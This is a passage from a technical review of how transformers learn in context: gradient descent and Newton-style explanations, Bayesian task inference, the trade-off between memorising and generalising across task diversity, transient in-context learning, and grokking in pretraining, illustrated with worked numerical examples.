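With two examples and a variance of 1, this is 0.5, which would give 7.5 in the example above. The weights can hold only one step size, and the one that is best on average is too large for this prompt, whose inputs are bigger than usual. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training reaches this optimum. Ahn and colleagues' results for deeper models are weaker. They mostly show that training could stop at certain gradient-based algorithms, without proving that these are the best solutions or that training finds them.

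At about the same time as von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, built a more complicated version in which several layers, including MLPs, take one gradient descent step on one example. They compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of standard methods, so their evidence does not show that training finds the weights they constructed. They found that small models behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like ordinary least squares, which solves for the best W directly.

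The simple construction needs x_i and y_i to share a position, but in a normal prompt they are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model on separate tokens. Its loss came to match the loss after one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before that, the first layer had begun to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. They infer that the first layer combines each input and its answer in one position, and the second layer performs the gradient step. This resembles the two-layer induction circuit, and they suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent in the prompt.

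Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers *mesa-optimisers*, a term from AI safety for a learned model that itself runs an optimisation. That optimisation minimises only the squared error on the examples in the prompt, so the result does not show that these models have goals beyond their current input.

### Deeper models and second-order methods

Plain gradient descent is no longer a good description of models with more layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several layers outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. These models instead matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer to correct for curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as W changes. Models with a standard softmax matched gradient descent less closely.

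Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers are doing something much faster. Their comparison is with iterative Newton, a *second-order* method, which uses the curvature as well as the gradient. For single numbers, least squares gives W = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i². Iterative Newton avoids the division by improving an estimate M of 1/Σ x_i²:

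M ← 2M − M² Σ x_i², and W = M Σ x_i y_i

In the doubling example Σ x_i² is 5, so M should approach 0.2. If it starts at 0.1, the two methods begin with the same prediction and then separate:

| Estimate | Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4th | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5th | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the relative error, so an error of 1/4 of the answer becomes 1/16 and then 1/256.

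Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with standard softmax attention on Garg and colleagues' task, with up to 40 examples per prompt. They then froze the model and trained a separate read-out for each layer to get its prediction. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers' predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

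They then made the inputs vary 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes very slow progress in the shallow ones. The transformer still performed like Newton's method with 21 iterations, the same number as before.

These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent in deep models, but they do not identify the algorithm. Fu and colleagues found a similar match with BFGS, another second-order method, and claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations, but again this does not show that training produces such a transformer. Their evidence comes from comparing predictions, whereas von Oswald and colleagues could match weights in a one-layer model. Fu and colleagues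 also note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterative Newton. Since GD++ already corrects for curvature, much of the remaining disagreement is about which methods to call gradient descent.

### Tests on pretrained language models

All of these transformers were trained on the same kind of regression problem they were later tested on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this leaves open what happens in a model trained on ordinary text. If some set of weights makes a transformer run gradient descent, then the architecture can express it, but showing that pretraining leads to such weights requires evidence from pretrained models.

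Some of their objections concern the weights. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would set more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Comparing sparsity is a weak test, because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

Shen and colleagues make a better argument from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time. Their reply defends the general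 idea but does not fully explain the measurements, because Shen and colleagues also tested two order-sensitive variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the prompted model was still considerably more sensitive to order than either.

They also compared LLaMA-7B prompted with one to eight examples to copies fine-tuned on the same examples. On four classification datasets, the prompted model was usually more accurate, and the two models' ten most likely next tokens differed substantially. On news classification, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and reaching 69 per cent took 512 examples.

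The low token overlap between the prompted and fine-tuned models is weak evidence that in-context learning differs from gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned copies that differed in learning rate and length of training. In addition, they trained for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which risks overfitting, while the constructions involve only about one gradient step per layer.

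Deutch and colleagues examined the main opposing evidence, a 2023 report by Dai and colleagues that examples in the prompt change a GPT-style model's internal activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples. One of Dai and colleagues' measures was the cosine similarity between the two changes in each attention layer's output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They rescaled the outputs to equal length before subtracting them to calculate the changes. Deutch and colleagues show that, after this rescaling, two random changes can score 0.25.

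They removed the rescaling and added a control that Dai and colleagues had not used, a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Over five datasets, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09. On similarity of attention patterns, the trained model averaged higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.15, but it was clearly ahead on only three of the five datasets. So Dai and colleagues' measurements give little support to the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning.

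The order in which layers compute is another reason to doubt that in-context learning is gradient descent. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients passed back from later layers, but in a single forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. When Deutch and colleagues fine-tuned each layer using only the prediction available at that layer, the average similarity of the attention outputs over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

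None of this refutes von Oswald and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues' claim is about the language model's own billions of weights. In the regression experiments, the transformer fits a small implicit model, such as W, held in its activations. A pretrained model could do this without behaving as if it had been fine-tuned. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and again found a gap, but they could not search all the places where an implicit model might be.

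### The prompt as an implicit change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect prompts and weights by a different route. Let a be the output of an attention layer at the query token when the prompt contains only the query, and a′ its output when the examples are there too. The MLP that follows starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Their theorem is that removing the examples and changing W to W + ΔW has exactly the same effect as keeping them, where

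ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The proof uses the identity aᵀa = ‖a‖². Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), and adding Wa gives Wa′. For example, with single numbers, let W = 4, a = 2 and a′ = 3, so that ΔW = 2. With the examples present, the MLP computes 4 × 3 = 12. Without them, the updated weight is 4 + 2 = 6, and the MLP computes 6 × 2 = 12.

The change has rank one, so every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector. Many other changes would also work, but this is the smallest. The theorem assumes that a is not zero, and its simple form omits the residual connection that carries a layer's input past the layer. With that connection, the equivalent change includes an added vector as well as a matrix, and Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to function vectors. Because ΔW depends on the query token, generally no single set of new weights could replace the prompt.

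Dherin and colleagues then add the prompt's tokens one at a time and show that the resulting sequence of weight changes has the form of gradient descent. The theorem holds for any prompt, including one with no task in it, and for any weights, including random ones, so it does not prove that in-context learning is gradient descent. It applies even to an untrained network, which learns nothing from its examples, and to a model whose answers get worse as it sees more examples.

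The gradient-descent form is equally general. Any sequence of changes to a matrix counts as gradient descent if one can choose a new loss at every step, and here the loss changes with every token. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the weight update as a computation "that is never performed on the hardware". To establish that the changes amount to learning, one would have to show that they reduce the error on the task. Dherin and colleagues prove this for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the result is again one step of gradient descent on the squared error. They also report that the implicit changes closely followed ordinary fine-tuning in models trained on regression.

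### Narrowing down a latent task

The Bayesian account begins with the pretraining text. In the model that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, every document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which determines how its tokens follow one another. To predict the next token well, a language model has to work out the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt exploits the same ability:

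P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over all concepts. As the examples accumulate, the probability should concentrate on the concept they share.

Suppose there are just two concepts, lists of capitals and lists of largest cities, and that 20 per cent of such lists in the pretraining text are of capitals. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the entries in either kind of list are slips that give the other city. The query is Turkey, whose capital is Ankara and whose largest city is Istanbul:

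| Latest example in the prompt | Probability that the task is capitals | Probability of "Ankara" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Peru → Lima | 20% | 26% |
| Australia → Canberra | 69% | 65% |
| Canada → Ottawa | 95% | 86% |
| Brazil → Brasília | 99% | 90% |

Lima is equally likely in both kinds of list, so the first example leaves the odds that the list is of capitals at 1 to 4. Canberra is nine times as likely in a list of capitals, so the second example raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 per cent.

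Real prompts do not look like pretraining text. A biography might go from a person's name to their nationality and then their occupation, whereas a prompt goes from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still reach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if each example adds more information about the concept than the unusual transitions between examples remove. They assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept.

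To test the idea, the researchers generated a small artificial corpus with this structure. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context after training on it, and did better when given more examples or longer ones. When the researchers removed the hidden concepts from the corpus, in-context learning failed, as the theory predicts. But larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain.

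Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. Min and colleagues' result with random labels fits the Bayesian account well, because the rest of the prompt can still indicate the task. But this evidence is indirect, since a model could recognise a task without weighing probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

A more exact test uses the *martingale property*. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more example. For instance, if a model gives the label "positive" a probability of 60 per cent, and another "positive" would raise this to 70 per cent, then another "negative" must lower it to 45 per cent, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply prior knowledge for statistical predictions, cites both evidence that language models violate this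 property and a study that found their behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning. A violation rules out Bayesian inference only if the model treats the examples as interchangeable. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples are not quite interchangeable, and the models trained on the artificial corpus were also sensitive to order.

### Where the accounts disagree

In the regression experiments, the two accounts can both be right. When w comes from a bell curve centred on zero and the answers contain no noise, the Bayesian prediction matches the least-squares prediction. Gradient descent and iterative Newton both approach this prediction step by step. Bayesian inference then describes the prediction a well-trained model should reach, and the two algorithms describe how its layers compute it.

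Gradient descent and Bayesian inference give different predictions when training covers only a few tasks. Suppose that y is either x or 2x in every training prompt, and the model then sees the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) with the query 3. One gradient step of size 0.4 gives 9, the correct answer. A Bayesian whose prior contains only the two training rules would answer 6 at most, however many examples it saw. Whether a trained transformer behaves more like gradient descent or the Bayesian depends on task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in its training data.

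The accounts also differ on how much prior frequency and labels should matter. A Bayesian learner needs fewer examples for tasks that were common in pretraining, while the one-step formula ignores how common a task was. In that formula, reversing the sign of every y_i reverses the prediction, and random labels make the prediction useless. Models can still succeed on familiar tasks when the labels are random, which counts against this simple form of gradient descent as an explanation for those tasks. Large models' ability to follow unfamiliar labels is easier to explain as fitting the examples, although a Bayesian learner could also follow them if the unfamiliar mapping had some prior probability.

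The evidence that trained weights closely match gradient descent, and that layers match Newton iterations, comes only from small transformers trained on regression. The work on pretrained models described here has mostly compared outputs or overall changes in activations, and includes no comparable result. A more direct test would look in a pretrained model for a running estimate of the rule, alter that estimate by patching between two layers, and check whether later layers use the examples to correct it. Gradient descent and Newton's method both predict such a correction, but it would not be expected if the model had simply selected a known task.

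## When learning from context competes with memorising

A model trained on a fixed set of tasks can either store the tasks in its weights or learn a general method for working out a task from the prompt. These two solutions resemble memorising and generalising in modular addition, except that the model memorises whole tasks instead of single sums. The training data largely determine which solution a model reaches, but the solution can change as training continues.

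### Data that favour learning from context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence showed eight labelled images, then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights. In *bursty* sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could copy its label from there instead.

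Two tests separated these strategies. The test of in-context learning used characters that the model had never seen, labelled 0 or 1 at random in each sequence. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters, but the final one did not appear earlier in the sequence.

Training on more bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further rise to 12,800 by rotating and reflecting the images. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also became stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more. More varied drawings make the task harder, but they interfered more with memorising the labels than with using the context.

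None of these models kept both abilities, although large language models clearly have both. The team then made some characters much more common than others, with the r-th most common appearing at a rate proportional to

1 / r^s

With s = 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. With s = 1, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters make up about 29 per cent of all draws. The model memorised the labels of those ten and could still learn new characters from context. With larger values of s, it lost the ability to learn from context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly match the distribution at s = 1, which may help explain why language models can both memorise and learn from context. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that the best value of s may depend on the training set-up.

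Architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never learned in context on these data, though LSTMs did learn in context on Xie and colleagues' artificial corpus.

### How many tasks are enough

Regression allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can calculate the best possible predictions for each solution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used prompts with up to 16 noisy examples, as in the regression experiments described earlier. But they drew each prompt's weight vector w from a fixed list of M vectors instead of generating a new one, so the task diversity was M.

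A model that has stored the list should weight each vector by how well it fits the examples:

w_mem = Σ w_i e^(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ e^(−E_i/2σ²)

Here E_i is the total squared error of vector i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. A model that allows for any vector, including ones outside the list, should use *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. For single numbers, this is

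w_gen = Σ x_j y_j / (Σ x_j² + σ²)

Suppose again that y was either x or 2x in training, but the prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow y = 3x. The correct answer for x = 3 is then 9. With σ² at 0.25, the stored rules y = x and y = 2x have squared errors of 20 and 5, so nearly all the weight goes to y = 2x, and the prediction is 6. Ridge regression gives w = 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts about 8.6.

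Both solutions are forms of in-context learning, but the memorising solution is task recognition and the other is task learning. The memorising solution is more accurate on tasks from the list because it has fewer possibilities to rule out.

With up to about 64 tasks, the trained transformers closely matched the memorising solution. With more tasks, they became more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising solution would have. To find where this shift happened, Raventós and colleagues increased the training data per task. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data brought the model closer to the memorising solution. Above it, the extra data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

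To test whether models above the threshold only needed more time to memorise, the team trained smaller models for four times as long. Their threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below it, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The training time before this turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by nearly 40 per cent.

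The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is a modest increase given how fast the space of possible tasks grows. Making the small model deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

### Modular arithmetic from the prompt

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, brought the arithmetic of the grokking experiments into the prompt. Each of their tasks has the form

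z = ax + by mod 29

with a and b hidden from the model. There are 29 × 29 = 841 such tasks. A prompt lists up to 32 examples, each consisting of x, y and z, and the model predicts every z. The team held out some tasks and some pairs (x, y), so they could test the model on new pairs for a familiar task and on entirely new tasks.

A model can solve a new task without finding a and b. Suppose the prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 13 and (2, 1) gives 11, and the query is (4, 5). Twice the first pair plus the second makes (4, 5), so the answer is 2 × 13 + 11 = 37, which wraps round to 8. The hidden rule was a = 3 and b = 5, which also gives 8. In general, the model needs numbers c₁ and c₂ such that

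c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) = (x, y) mod 29

and the answer is then c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ mod 29.

The models' successes fit this method. After one example, they got a new pair right when it was a multiple of the pair they had seen. After several examples, they also solved many pairs that were not multiples of any earlier pair, so they must have been combining examples. A model with four transformer blocks (each an attention layer and an MLP) combined examples well, while a two-block model could rescale them but often failed to combine them.

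The models' internal features resembled those in grokked networks. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, so multiplying these numbers adds their exponents, which a network can represent as rotation. For example, 4 is 27² and 21 is 27³, so multiplying 4 by 27 gives 21. One first-layer head arranged the pairs (x, y) in circles of 28 positions, and arranged those circles in a larger circle. This pattern deteriorated in models trained on too few tasks to solve new ones. The evidence for the heads' roles is mainly observational, so it is weaker than the ablation evidence for the modular addition circuit.

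With six blocks, the models solved held-out tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks. Their accuracy on the training tasks fell as their accuracy on held-out tasks rose, which suggests that a general method was replacing memorisation. Models needed at least two blocks to solve held-out tasks. The two-block model failed with 256 training tasks and succeeded with 512, but its accuracy on the training tasks fell substantially.

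The six-block model with 256 training tasks learned to solve new tasks from context, but its accuracy on them later fell, so the researchers had to stop training early to keep the ability. The four-block model still had the ability at the end of training. He et al. attribute the decline to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and to the deeper model having enough capacity for the memorising circuits to dominate.

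As in grokking, the models form circular representations and generalise only with enough training data, and memorising appears to compete with computing. He and colleagues also describe the models as learning the training tasks first and combining them later. But their main transition appears across separate models trained on different numbers of tasks, which does not establish a long delay between fitting the training tasks and solving new ones. Training accuracy also fell in these experiments, whereas in grokking it stays near 100 per cent. The decline in the six-block model is the opposite of what happens in grokking.

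The team also chose tasks in groups of four with shared values of a or b, and included every task equally often in each batch. When they chose tasks at random, the loss typically stayed on a plateau indefinitely. General text isn't arranged this way, so the number of tasks alone may not predict when a language model would learn a comparable method.

### How the ability fades

Chan and colleagues had already noticed that some models relied on the context early in training and on their weights later. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that in-context learning can be transient across a range of model sizes and datasets. They trained models on data that could be solved by either in-context or in-weights learning. In-context learning appeared and then gave way to in-weights learning while the training loss kept falling,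 so the loss alone did not reveal that an ability was disappearing. This could matter for developers who train small models for a long time to save on running costs.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the circuits behind the change. They used a two-layer transformer without MLPs and shortened the Omniglot task to two labelled images and a query. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing.

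Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. If a test prompt swaps the labels and then asks about X, a network that follows the prompt answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. When tested this way, the network followed the prompt early in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the network settled on relying on its weights.

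However, it had not switched to pure in-weights learning. The network barely beat chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but when that label was present and attached to the wrong character, the network chose it 98.7 per cent of the time. It had stored which label belonged to each character, but could use this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt. The team call this hybrid *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

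The hybrid strategy reuses half of the induction circuit. In both strategies, second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. First-layer heads attend to the previous token during in-context learning, but to their own position under the hybrid strategy. To test the first layer's role, the researchers replaced the second layer and output matrix in every checkpoint with those from the end of training. After the initial plateau, in-context learning rose and fell almost exactly as before. When they froze the first layer at a particular checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point. This is strong evidence that the first layer drives the switch between strategies.

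The hybrid also helps in-context learning to appear. When labels changed at random between sequences, only in-context learning could work, and the network was stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a finished hybrid network. That layer might have kept something from the finished network's earlier period of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with a network trained only on data that the hybrid could solve. Its second layer helped too, but only if they took it from a point between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching to the usual bursty data no longer produced any in-context learning.

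Singh and colleagues summarise this in a toy model that extends the product abc used to explain the sudden formation of induction heads. With single numbers and all targets set to 1, its loss is

L = ((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + κ(ad)²

Here a stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, d for its role in the hybrid, and b and c for the parts they share. The last term penalises having both a and d. Pure in-context learning (a = b = c = 1, d = 0) has a loss of μ, while the pure hybrid (b = c = d = 1, a = 0) has a loss of zero. In the full model, d is a longer vector than a and so takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore appears first, but the hybrid eventually replaces it.

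If μ were zero, nothing would make the faster strategy fade. To approximate this, the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the query, which makes it easier to find. In-context learning then persisted. The same change worked in 12-layer transformers, but the evidence there is weaker. In-context learning fades so slowly in these models that, even without the change, it had not disappeared by the end of training.

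### Fit against complexity

There are two general explanations of why a model would learn a method that works on new tasks and then abandon it. One is about the trade-off between fit and complexity, and the other is about how quickly circuits form.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, develop the first. They treat a model's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictions, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how the weights should change during training. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

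γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the loss of the memorising solution is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that solution is. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence from the data accumulates. Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, so the model generalises. Later, the difference in loss outweighs it. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

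N* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the difference in complexity quadruples the time before the switch. Adding tasks makes the stored list more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the time before the ability fades should grow faster than the number of tasks. The researchers observed this in a simple task where the model estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn.

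The theory fits very well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to a subset of results from 11 training runs and predicted the outputs of models trained under other conditions. They repeated this with different settings for the urn task, regression and classification, and in regression the theory explained 97 per cent of the variance on average. Applying the theory doesn't require access to the models' weights, but it does require knowing the two solutions in advance, and nobody has a list of such solutions for a language model.

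The complexity term is the weakest part of the theory. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing the code and data for each solution with standard software, then raising the compressed size to a fitted power. They acknowledge that a short program is not necessarily easy for a transformer to learn. Larger MLPs favoured memorising, which the theory fits with a smaller penalty on complexity, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should shrink.

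Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about models trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that further training only brought such models closer to the generalising solution. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity. This is hard to settle by experiment, because a model that shows no shift towards memorising by the end of a training run might still do so if trained for much longer.

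### Speed and capacity

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attributed the transition between memorising and generalising to differences in learning speed, while other researchers attributed it to limits on capacity. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) find that both matter, at different levels of task diversity.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, with each symbol depending only on the one before, much like the sequences Edelman and colleagues used. The probabilities came from a fixed list of K sets, or *chains*, instead of changing with every sequence. The network could generalise by counting pairs of symbols with an induction head, or it could identify the chain and use the probabilities it had stored for that chain.

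The memorising circuit works differently from an induction head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector. The last MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities. Patching the task vector from one chain into a sequence from another made the network predict according to the first chain. A simplified version of this circuit could also generalise if the vector was large enough and the training chains were diverse enough, so finding a task vector does not prove that a model has memorised its tasks.

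Two thresholds separate the outcomes:

| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | memorises without forming an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | generalises first, then memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | generalises and is not expected to memorise |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model memorises the chains compared with how quickly it forms an induction head. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but the induction head forms after about the same number of steps regardless of the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this steady timing to weak correlations in the sequences, which push both halves of the circuit in the right direction from the start. Whichever solution develops faster accounts for more of the prediction, which leaves a weaker training signal for the other. With 94 chains, models trained from some seeds formed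 an induction head early and others never did.

The team tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the lower threshold. Speeding up memorising, by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. These interventions are better evidence that the two processes compete than the timing alone.

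The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. The period during which the network generalised before memorising grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the period is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. In the simplified circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the last MLP.

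The threshold Raventós and colleagues found in regression is probably closer to the upper one, because it separates models that eventually move towards memorising from those that do not. This would also fit their finding that enlarging a small model raised the threshold.

### Comparison with grokking

The circuit-efficiency account of grokking, which predicts a critical dataset size, rests on similar reasoning. In in-context learning, memorising becomes less efficient as the number of tasks grows, rather than the number of examples, while a method for inferring tasks stays about equally efficient however many there are. The task-diversity threshold thus corresponds to the critical dataset size.

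The parallel fails on what happens during training:

| | Grokking | Transience |
|---|---|---|
| Learned first | storing the examples | inferring tasks from the prompt |
| Learned later | computing the rule | storing the tasks, or the hybrid |
| Main advantage of the later solution | same fit with smaller weights | better fit to the training data |
| Performance on new cases | rises late | rises, then falls |

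A network can memorise a few thousand sums quickly, but it takes a long time to store hundreds of chains and learn to recognise each one from a noisy sequence. An induction head can form before the network has memorised the chains, which reverses the order seen in grokking.

Training also ends up favouring opposite solutions in the two settings. In modular addition, the memorising and general solutions both get every training example right, so weight decay can favour the general one, which has smaller weights. In the regression and chain experiments, a model that has memorised the list of tasks predicts better than one that has to infer each task from scratch, so training keeps favouring memorisation as long as the model has enough capacity.

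This may also explain why weight decay affects the two thresholds differently. In grokking, where neither solution fits the training data better, weight decay generally left the critical dataset size unchanged. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, memorising gives a lower training loss, but a stronger penalty on the weights can cancel that advantage. Weight decay should then lower the number of tasks needed to generalise, as they observed.

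A model that learns from prompts might still grok if it could memorise its tasks quickly but lacked the capacity to memorise them well. In Gibson and colleagues' terms, the speed threshold would have to be higher than the capacity threshold. Their strongest intervention raised the speed threshold to roughly 900 chains, still far below the capacity threshold of 7,000. An experiment could combine that intervention with a much smaller final MLP and look for a delay like the one in modular addition.

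## Whether language models grok in pretraining and reinforcement learning

The definition of grokking does not apply easily to pretraining. A model sees most of the text only once, and nobody divides examples of an ability such as subject-verb agreement into training and held-out sets. The training loss also stays well above zero, because no model can fully predict ordinary text. Researchers looking for grokking must therefore choose what counts as fitted and what counts as unseen, and their results depend heavily on those choices.

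### Combining two stored facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, kept the standard definition of grokking and only moved the task closer to language. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them. For example, "Tess's teacher is Ines" and "Ines's home town is Oslo" together give "Tess's teacher's home town is Oslo". The model had to produce the conclusion without writing out the step in between. They held out some of the conclusions for testing.

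The model was trained on data with 2,000 entities and 7.2 training conclusions for every basic fact. After about 14,000 steps, it got over 99 per cent of its training examples right, but its accuracy on held-out conclusions had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy came close to 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. This is clearly grokking, but it took more than 1,000 passes over the data.

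The delay depended on φ, the number of training conclusions per basic fact. With φ at 18, held-out accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the model had finished fitting its training data. This result contradicts Wang and colleagues' own claim that transformers learn this skill only through grokking. When they added entities but kept φ fixed, the gap between the training and held-out curves hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

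Their explanation is still a version of circuit efficiency. If there are A basic facts, a memorising circuit has to store all of them and every conclusion as well. A circuit that combines facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one for the first step and one for the second:

N_mem = (1 + φ)A and N_gen ≤ 2A

So memorising requires at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much storage as generalising, which is 4.1 times at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times at φ = 18. The number of facts cancels out. In modular addition, extra examples enlarge only the memorising circuit, but here extra entities enlarge both circuits. The two results are compatible, and φ is the better quantity to compare across tasks.

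The team patched activations at successive checkpoints to follow the circuit through training. Before the model began to generalise, it already computed the middle entity (Ines, in the example) by the fifth layer, but changing the activation there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, as the upper layers learned to look up the second fact.

This also explains why the model never learned to combine some of the basic facts, even after 2 million steps. The team had included 5 per cent of the facts in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion, so training did not reward storing a second copy of them in the upper layers. When the task was to compare two entities, the model did generalise to facts it had only seen on their own.

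*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that, in transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers, a model that has not grokked already follows the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data as one that has. On this account, grokking fits memorised facts into an existing structure. The architecture may explain why this differs from Wang and colleagues' account, since shared weights give every layer access to the same stored facts.

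*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) tests grokking on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining real facts. It adds synthetic data to raise φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, and reports that even factually wrong additions can help. Because the high ratio was engineered, the result doesn't show that a model would grok the same skill from ordinary text.

### Copying random strings

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that language models grok copying during pretraining. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of general text. Each test prompt contained 50 strings of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to supply the next six. The training loss flattened after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion.

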